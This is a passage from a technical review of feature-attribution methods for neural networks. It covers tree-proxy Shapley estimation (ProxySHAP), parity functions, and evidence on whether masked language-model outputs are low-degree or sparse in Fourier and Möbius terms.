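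The exact part goes directly from the leaves to the scores, without Fourier coefficients. Suppose a leaf with value c requires r features to be present and ℓ to be absent. If features arrive in random order, the prediction rises by c when the last required feature arrives before any forbidden one, and falls by c when a forbidden feature then arrives. The leaf's Shapley contribution is therefore c(r − 1)! ℓ!/(r + ℓ)! for each required feature and −c r!(ℓ − 1)!/(r + ℓ)! for each forbidden one. For the depth-2 tree above, this gives:

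| Leaf | Value | "never" | "fails" |
|---|---|---|---|
| both present | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| only "never" | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| only "fails" | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| neither | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| **Sum** | | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The network's Shapley values are 1.67 for "never", 0.67 for "fails" and 1.67 for "impress". The tree's value for "impress" is zero because the tree never tests that word. The residual's Shapley values are 0.17, 0.17 and 1.67, and adding them to the tree's values gives the network's.

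Thies and colleagues give a general formula for a leaf's contribution to any score that is a weighted sum of Möbius coefficients. With this formula, each score needs only one pass over the leaves, whereas the Fourier method can take up to 4^d steps per tree. In their timings, the direct method was from 2 to more than 10,000 times as fast, except on some shallow trees.

### When the correction helps

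The correction to each score uses all the sampled masks, averaging the residual v − t multiplied by a signed weight that depends on the score. For Banzhaf interactions under uniform masks, this is the same as running the Low-degree algorithm on v − t and multiplying by 2^k. The noise in the average is proportional to the size of the residual, so a good fit makes the correction smaller and more precise.

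The noise also grows with the number of features in the interaction. Applying Thies and colleagues' variance formula to a residual that is +1 or −1 on every mask gives these approximate standard errors for Shapley interactions, with 2,000 independent masks spread evenly over all sizes:

| Features in the input | Single feature | Pair | Triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 1.7 |

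The correction is reliable for single features at either length, but for triples among 100 features its noise would obscure most real effects. Thies and colleagues recommend it for interactions mainly when an input has fewer than 30 features, or when the number of masks is much larger than n^(k−1) for interactions of up to k features. The open-source library shapiq, which includes ProxySHAP, applies the correction by default, so users with long inputs may want to switch it off.

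The experiments covered 54 datasets of tables, images, text and molecules. ProxySHAP generally had lower errors, often by orders of magnitude, than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, a regression method for interactions. On 200 image–caption pairs with about 60 to 72 features, it was also better than ProxySPEX and the original regression method at ranking the features to insert or delete. The correction didn't improve those explanations and made them take about ten times as long to compute.

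The difference in error between ProxySPEX and ProxySHAP partly reflects their different aims. ProxySPEX discards small coefficients to keep its surrogate short, and Thies and colleagues found that its errors approached ProxySHAP's as it kept more coefficients. They also gave both methods the same default trees, instead of the tuned ones that ProxySPEX normally uses.

For most of the larger tabular problems, the model being explained was itself a tree ensemble, which favours a tree proxy, as Thies and colleagues acknowledge. ProxySHAP kept its advantage on neural networks, but for most of these, exact scores were available only for inputs of up to 25 features.

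### A parity that the trees miss

Parity functions are the hardest case for this approach. Suppose v is the product of x_i over five of 100 features. Testing any one feature leaves the average of v at zero in both branches, so no first test reduces the error. Later tests don't reduce it either, until a path has tested four of the five features and then tests the fifth.

In a finite sample, chance differences determine the early tests. If this amounts to choosing features at random, a given path has about a 1 in 800,000 chance of starting with four of the five relevant features. An ensemble of 5,000 trees of depth 5 has 80,000 four-test paths, so there is roughly a 10% chance that even one of them does, and that path would cover only a sixteenth of the masks. A two-feature parity, such as a double negation, is much less of a problem, because a path needs only one lucky test and boosting provides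 thousands of chances.

Butler and colleagues ran a similar test with a sum of ten parity terms, each on a random set of five features. The sum had none of the smaller terms that would guide a tree, and the boosted trees performed poorly. SPEX suits such a function better because its search doesn't depend on those smaller terms.

The residual correction can recover the Shapley values when the ensemble misses a high-order term, but it cannot recover the term. Let v be the parity of nine out of twenty features, with v = 1 on the full input. Each of the nine has a Shapley value of 2/9, or about 0.22. Trees of depth 6 cannot contain a nine-feature term, so a well-regularised ensemble predicts nearly zero everywhere and gives every feature a Shapley value near zero. The residual is then almost equal to v, and with 2,000 masks the correction estimates each Shapley value with a standard error of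 about 0.06.

The result is nine roughly equal scores, which an additive function could also produce. To discover the parity, the analyst would have to request the score of the right one of the 167,960 sets of nine features.

Even this partial correction fails if the trees memorise the sampled masks. ProxySHAP calculates the residuals on the same masks used to fit the trees, so memorisation brings the residuals close to zero and the correction changes little. Fitting on one half of the masks and correcting with the other would avoid this, but Thies and colleagues found that reusing all the masks was more accurate on their problems.

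An analyst can detect a poor fit by running the network on a few hundred fresh uniform masks and calculating the ensemble's R² on them. For the parities above, R² would be about zero or below, which would clearly show that the ensemble's coefficients can't be read as the network's.

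## Do masked neural networks have few and low-order terms?

Every method that estimates v from a sample of masks relies on v being simple in some way. Harmonica needs most of the variance to be in low-degree terms, SPEX needs a few large parity coefficients, and the sparse Möbius transform needs few conjunctions. A function can have one of these properties without the others, though papers often treat them as the same property.

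### Three separate claims

| Function of 100 features | Degree | Parity terms | Conjunction terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of x_i x_j over all pairs | 2 | 4,950 | 5,051 |
| Parity of 20 chosen features | 20 | 1 | 1,048,576 |
| 1 if 20 chosen features are all present | 20 | 1,048,576 | 1 |

The sum over pairs has low degree but needs thousands of terms in either basis. Each of the other two functions is sparse in only one basis, and neither has low degree.

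Evidence for one claim therefore doesn't necessarily support another. Kang and colleagues state that the value functions of deep networks are sparse and low-degree in the parity basis. The papers they cite for this include *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, which is about conjunctions, and one by Yang and Salman, which analyzes degree.

### What the low-degree bias covers

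The idea that networks favour low-degree terms grew out of work on ordinary frequencies. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018) showed that networks learn the low-frequency parts of a function first, and that random changes to a trained network's parameters disturb these parts less than the high-frequency ones.

For binary inputs, degree takes the place of frequency. *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* (2022) reports that networks tend to learn low-degree parity terms first, and proves this for simple linear models. According to *Differentiable Logic Synthesis* (2026), Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause found in 2023 that a similar bias made networks generalise worse on functions of bits, so they added a regulariser that helps a network learn higher-degree coefficients.

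*Neural Redshift* (2024) finds some spectral bias in common architectures even without gradient descent, the usual training procedure, so training is not the only cause of this bias. Yang and Salman (2019) analysed the spectra of very wide networks on binary inputs.

Symmetry limits what a bias of this kind can explain. In a fully connected network whose weights are random, independent and symmetric around zero, renumbering the inputs or swapping +1 and −1 on one of them doesn't change the distribution of such networks. All sets of the same size therefore have the same expected squared coefficient. The architecture can make this value larger for pairs than for triples, but not larger for "never fails" than for any other pair. If a few pairs dominate after training, this must be due to the data and the task.

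*Spectral Regularization Allows Data-frugal Learning over Combinatorial Spaces* (2022) makes the same distinction. It interprets the earlier results as a bias towards "dense and low-frequency" representations and treats sparsity as a separate preference that the researcher has to add.

These studies also differ from removal-based explanation because they train a network on bits and expand it in those same bits, whereas a film-review network never learned to predict scores from z_A, z_B and z_C. If the network is a polynomial of degree M in its input numbers and the replacement values are fixed, then v has degree at most M, because each input number is a linear function of a single z_i and powers of z_i equal z_i. But real networks are not low-degree polynomials, so the bias makes a low-degree v plausible but does not prove it.

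A bias also does not prevent a network from learning a high-degree function. Ren and colleagues trained a small network to determine whether a ten-digit binary sequence contained an odd or even number of 1s, and it classified all 1,000 training examples correctly.

### Sensitivity and the average degree

Butler and colleagues cite Hahn and Rofin (2024) as evidence that transformers have low degree. Hahn and Rofin prove that transformers computing functions whose output changes under many single-bit flips occupy isolated points in parameter space when inputs are long. Small changes to the weights destroy the behaviour, which makes it hard to learn.

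Sensitivity to single flips has an exact relation to degree. The influence of a feature is the sum of f̂(S)² over the sets that contain it, so adding up all the influences counts each set once per member:

Σ_i influence(i) = Σ_S |S| f̂(S)²

Dividing this total by the variance of v gives the average degree, weighted by each term's share of the variance. In "never fails to impress", the influences add up to 7.75 and the variance is 4.4375, so the average degree is about 1.75.

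A bias against high sensitivity still allows substantial interactions between features. The parity of five features has an average degree of only five, regardless of input length. A conjunction of twenty features has almost no average sensitivity, because flipping a single feature can change its value on only about one in 50,000 uniformly random masks. The bias also has no bearing on whether the expansion has few terms.

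An analyst can use the formula to test the low-degree claim directly. The analyst draws a uniform mask and a random feature, runs the network with the feature present and absent, and squares half the difference between the outputs. The average of these squares, multiplied by n, estimates the total influence, with no need to list or search for candidate terms. If the average degree were 2, terms with ten or more features could account for at most a fifth of the variance.

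### The proof that sparse conjunctions emerge

Ren and colleagues offer a proof that networks encode few large conjunctions. Let ū(k) be the average of v(S) − v(∅) over all masks that keep exactly k features. The proof has three conditions:

- **Limited order:** no conjunction of more than M features has a nonzero coefficient.
- **Monotonicity:** ū(k) never falls as k grows, so the network is on average more confident when it sees more of the input.
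- **Slow decay:** for every k′ ≤ k, ū(k′) ≥ (k′/k)^p ū(k), where p is a positive constant. Confidence may fall under masking, but no faster than a power of the fraction kept.

These conditions concern averages, and the link from averages to coefficients is a counting argument. A random mask that keeps k of n features contains all of a given set of j features with probability (k choose j)/(n choose j). If A_j is the sum of the Möbius coefficients of all sets of size j, then

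ū(k) = Σ_j [(k choose j)/(n choose j)] A_j

Slow decay implies that ū(k) is at most k^p ū(1), and monotonicity implies that it is nonnegative. Ren and colleagues use these bounds to derive that each A_j grows roughly as n^(p+δ), where δ is a correction term.

The last step turns the sum into a count. Let η_j be A_j divided by the sum of the *absolute* coefficients of that size, which measures how little the positive and negative effects cancel. If R_j of the coefficients are at least τ in absolute value, their absolute values add up to at least R_j τ, so

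R_j ≤ |A_j| / (τ|η_j|)

η_j is the weak point because the three conditions restrict A_j but not the cancellation. Suppose each of 100 features adds 1 on its own, half of the 4,950 pairs add another 1, and the other half subtract 1. The pair effects cancel on average, so ū(k) = k. The function has order 2, is monotone, and satisfies slow decay with p = 1, yet every pair has a coefficient as large in magnitude as a single feature's.

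Ren and colleagues acknowledge that their bound becomes much larger when effects nearly cancel, but call this an extreme situation. More recent evidence suggests cancellation is common in language models. In *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, about half of the conjunctions and disjunctions that disappeared early in fine-tuning had raised the target score and half had lowered it. These terms tended to involve many words. With further training, many large, mutually cancelling terms emerged again.

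The running example fails two of the conditions. Its averages are ū(1) = −0.67, ū(2) = 0 and ū(3) = 4. Showing one word lowers the score on average, which violates monotonicity, and no value of p satisfies slow decay because ū(1) is negative. This can easily happen with a phrase whose meaning depends on negation.

### Whether real networks meet the conditions

Ren and colleagues checked monotonicity and slow decay on three language models, using 1,000 sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. In each sentence, the features were ten content words, and the other words stayed in place. The output was the log-odds of the next word. Ten words form 1,024 possible sets, and a set's coefficient counts as large here if it is above 5% of the largest one.

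| Network | Monotone sentences | Large coefficients, monotone sentences | Large coefficients, other sentences | Theoretical bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 90% | 29 | 43 | 198 |
| LLaMA-7B | 85% | 51 | 80 | 293 |
| Aquila-7B | 87% | 30 | 66 | 184 |

The fitted p was about 0.9 to 1.5, except for the small network trained on odd and even counts, where it was between 9.9 and 19.7. A bound of order n^p is useless at those values.

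The percentages in the first column probably overstate how often the condition holds. Ren and colleagues discarded sentences where the model predicted a word such as "the", and sentences where the full input scored less than 1 to 3 points above the empty one, with the threshold depending on the network. These exclusions remove many cases in which the average output doesn't rise.

The limited-order condition was hardly restrictive, because with ten words as features and M set to 9, it excluded only the set of all ten. Ren and colleagues show separately that large conjunctions had near-zero coefficients, but they first processed the outputs with a procedure that favours sparse results.

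Comparing the actual counts with the bound doesn't test the theory either. By the definition of η_j, |A_j|/|η_j| is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients for subsets of size j. That sum divided by τ is an upper bound on the number of large coefficients in any table, including a random one. The three conditions affect only how the bound grows with n, which can't be observed when every sentence has ten features.

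Sparsity also appeared in sentences where monotonicity failed and the proof doesn't apply. Fewer than 8% of the sets had large coefficients there, so something other than the proof's conditions must be responsible. "Sparse" here means few compared with 1,024 possible terms, which still leaves three to eight terms per word.

*How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026) repeats the usual justification for slow decay, which is that objects are often partly hidden in real applications, so a well-trained network learns to classify them from what remains visible. The ResNet that Jain and colleagues tested is a counterexample, since its predictions broke down on partly blacked-out photographs. An analyst should therefore measure ū(k) for the network and the filling in question. Ren and colleagues note that a sample of masks at each size is enough, so the number of runs is proportional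 to n.

The 2026 fine-tuning study directly tests the proof's conclusion. For 20 inputs to versions of Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 with three to seven billion parameters, a few conjunctions and disjunctions had large values and most had values close to zero.

### How much variance lies at each degree

The most direct measurements of degree come from the *SPEX* experiments, although Kang and colleagues didn't present them that way. Faith-Banzhaf scores give the best-fitting polynomial of a given degree under uniform masks, so the rise in R² when the degree limit goes from 1 to 2 is the share of variance on pairs, and likewise for higher degrees. The table below gives these shares, calculated by subtracting the published averages. An unknown-word token replaced the removed features. A dash marks a degree that Kang and colleagues did not fit.

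| Data and network | Features | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Degree 4 | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, DistilBERT | 8–15 words | 84% | 12% | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| | 16–31 words | 75% | 18% | 5% | – | 2% |
| | 32–63 words | 68% | 22% | – | – | 10% |
| DROP, Llama-3.2-3B | 32–63 words | 29% | 24% | – | – | 47% |
| HotpotQA, Llama-3.2-3B | 8–15 sentences | 38% | 25% | 14% | 7% | 16% |
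| | 16–31 sentences | 49% | 17% | 6% | – | 28% |
| | 32–63 sentences | 45% | 14% | – | – | 41% |

The remainder includes both terms above the highest fitted degree and errors in the fitted coefficients, so it is an upper limit on the variance from those terms.

The low-degree claim holds up well for film reviews, where single words and pairs account for at least 90% of the variance at every length in the table. The share from pairs grows as reviews get longer, so results on short inputs may not carry over to long ones.

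The claim is much weaker for question answering. On the shortest HotpotQA items, terms of degrees 1 to 4 explained 84% of the variance. The number of masks was many times the number of terms, so estimation error can explain only a small part of the remainder, and roughly 15% of the variance must lie on sets of five or more sentences. The function is still far from random, since a table of random numbers over twelve features would have about 19% of its variance on degrees 1 to 4.

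These figures do not show whether the terms are few, but *SPEX* itself found that about 118 parity terms were enough for an R² of 0.87 on reviews of 64 to 127 words.

### Whether the search creates the sparsity

A method that looks for sparse descriptions will tend to find them. This objection is strongest against the conjunction studies. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* extracts conjunctions and disjunctions together by splitting each output into a part for AND terms and a part for OR terms, choosing the split that minimises the sum of the absolute values of all the coefficients.

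The running example shows how much this freedom can achieve. Its expansion has six terms in conjunctions alone and six in disjunctions alone, but a mixture needs only four:

v = 3AB + 2ABC − 3(A or B) + 2(A or C)

This matches all eight masks. The network hasn't become simpler; the analyst has a larger vocabulary to choose from.

The procedure also adjusts the outputs to remove supposed noise. Each adjustment can be up to 1% of the difference between the outputs for the full and empty inputs in the 2026 study, and up to 4% in the earlier work by Ren and colleagues. The coefficient of a five-word conjunction combines 32 outputs, so adjustments of 4% can shift it by up to 128% of that difference, which is enough to erase a large coefficient as well as a spurious one.

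The outputs need some correction because Möbius coefficients amplify small errors. If the analyst left the errors in, a network with few real conjunctions would appear to have many. Without a control, though, the corrected result isn't evidence of sparsity.

Shuffling the outputs among masks of the same size would provide a control. It preserves ū(k), and therefore monotonicity and the value of p, but removes any dependence on particular words. If the procedure found nearly as few terms in the shuffled tables, the sparsity would come from the procedure or the averages, whereas many more terms would mean that it comes from the network's dependence on particular combinations of words.

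Suppose a surrogate with K parity terms has an R² of r on fresh uniform masks. By Parseval's identity, the coefficients of v on those K sets must hold at least a share r of the variance. This is true however the algorithm found the sets, so the result cannot be an artifact of the search. The fraction of nonzero coefficients that Kang and colleagues report, such as 10^−18 for the longest HotpotQA items, is not comparable evidence, because it describes the surrogate and any list short enough to store is a tiny fraction of 2^n.

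A low R² is harder to interpret because it can mean that v has many small terms or that the search missed some large ones. The estimate of average degree from single flips would help distinguish high-degree functions from low-degree functions with many terms.

### Conjunctions that uniform masks hide

SPEX can miss a large conjunction because few uniform masks keep all its features. For the same reason, a large conjunction contributes little to the variances in the table by degree. A conjunction of ten features that adds 1 to the output has a variance of about 0.001 under uniform masks, compared with 0.25 for a single feature with the same effect.

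Keeping more features makes the conjunction easier to detect but also makes it look mostly additive, as happened with "never fails" at p = 0.9. If each feature is kept with probability 0.95, the variance rises to 0.24, but 79% of it comes from single-feature terms in the basis for that probability.

The curve of ū(k) is more informative. With 100 features, removing ten at random leaves an average of 90% of an additive effect but only 33% of the effect of a ten-feature conjunction. Removing half leaves 50% of the additive effect and about 0.06% of the conjunction's. This gives some support to Ren and colleagues, because an output that required all ten words would not satisfy slow decay for any value of p. Their fitted values of p, which range from 0.9 to 1.5, make such a dominant conjunction unlikely in the sentences they tested.

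Large conjunctions with opposite signs can still cancel in the averages. A steep fall can also mean that the network performs badly on masked inputs in general. Deleting the suspected group one feature at a time, and then the same number of features outside it, would distinguish these cases.

### Whether masked inputs are too uninformative

The function v may look simple because masking destroys information the network needs for more complicated behaviour. A review with half its words replaced by an unknown-word token has little grammar left, so a network might react separately to a few strong words. The spectrum would then be simple, but it would describe how the network handles damaged text rather than intact text.

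This objection applies less to Ren and colleagues' test, where each sentence had at least 30 words and only ten could be masked, so even the "empty" input kept at least twenty. The *SPEX* experiments on reviews masked every word independently, so the objection is more serious there. A high R² doesn't answer it, because R² measures only how much of the variance left after masking is explained.

In a test on handwritten digits, Ren and colleagues also varied the size of the image regions from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7 pixels, and the conjunctions stayed sparse. This changed which features were masked, but the test did not vary the values that replaced them.

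To decide whether sparsity reflects only damaged text, an analyst would keep the network, input and features fixed and compare replacing the masked words with an unknown-word token, deleting them, and replacing them with plausible words sampled from another model. If damaged text were the only cause, the plausible words should produce more high-degree terms. The analyst should also report the standard deviation of v over the masks next to the difference in v between the full and empty inputs, to show how much of the network's behaviour survives masking.

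### Arithmetic and questions with several steps

Adding numbers or combining facts could require more terms than judging sentiment does. The table of variance by degree gives some support for this. Single words and pairs of words account for 90% of the variance in reviews of 32 to 63 words, but only 53% in DROP passages of the same length, where questions involve counting and adding.

The comparison is inconclusive because the network and the tracked output also differ between the two datasets, and either difference could change the spectrum. The number of terms SPEX returns is not a reliable guide either, since SPEX found fewer terms in the DROP passages than in the reviews even though its surrogate was much less accurate on DROP.

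Ren and colleagues argue that sparse conjunctions come from the task, especially the need to give stable answers on partly hidden inputs, and not from the architecture. Their network for telling odd counts from even ones fits this view, because it had an ordinary architecture but learned a task in which every digit matters, and it did not meet their conditions. Researchers studying spectral bias attribute at least part of the preference for low degree to the network and its training. The two explanations lead to different predictions for a language model that has learned to add reliably. If the task determines the spectrum, the spectrum's average degree should rise when the question requires more numbers.

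A test could give one model the same passage with two questions, one answered by a number in the text and the other by the sum of several. Both cases would use the same features, the same replacement and the log-odds of a one-word answer as the output. Comparing the average degrees from single flips would then show whether the extra steps need higher-order terms, and comparing ū(k) would show whether the sum depends on a conjunction that uniform masks miss.
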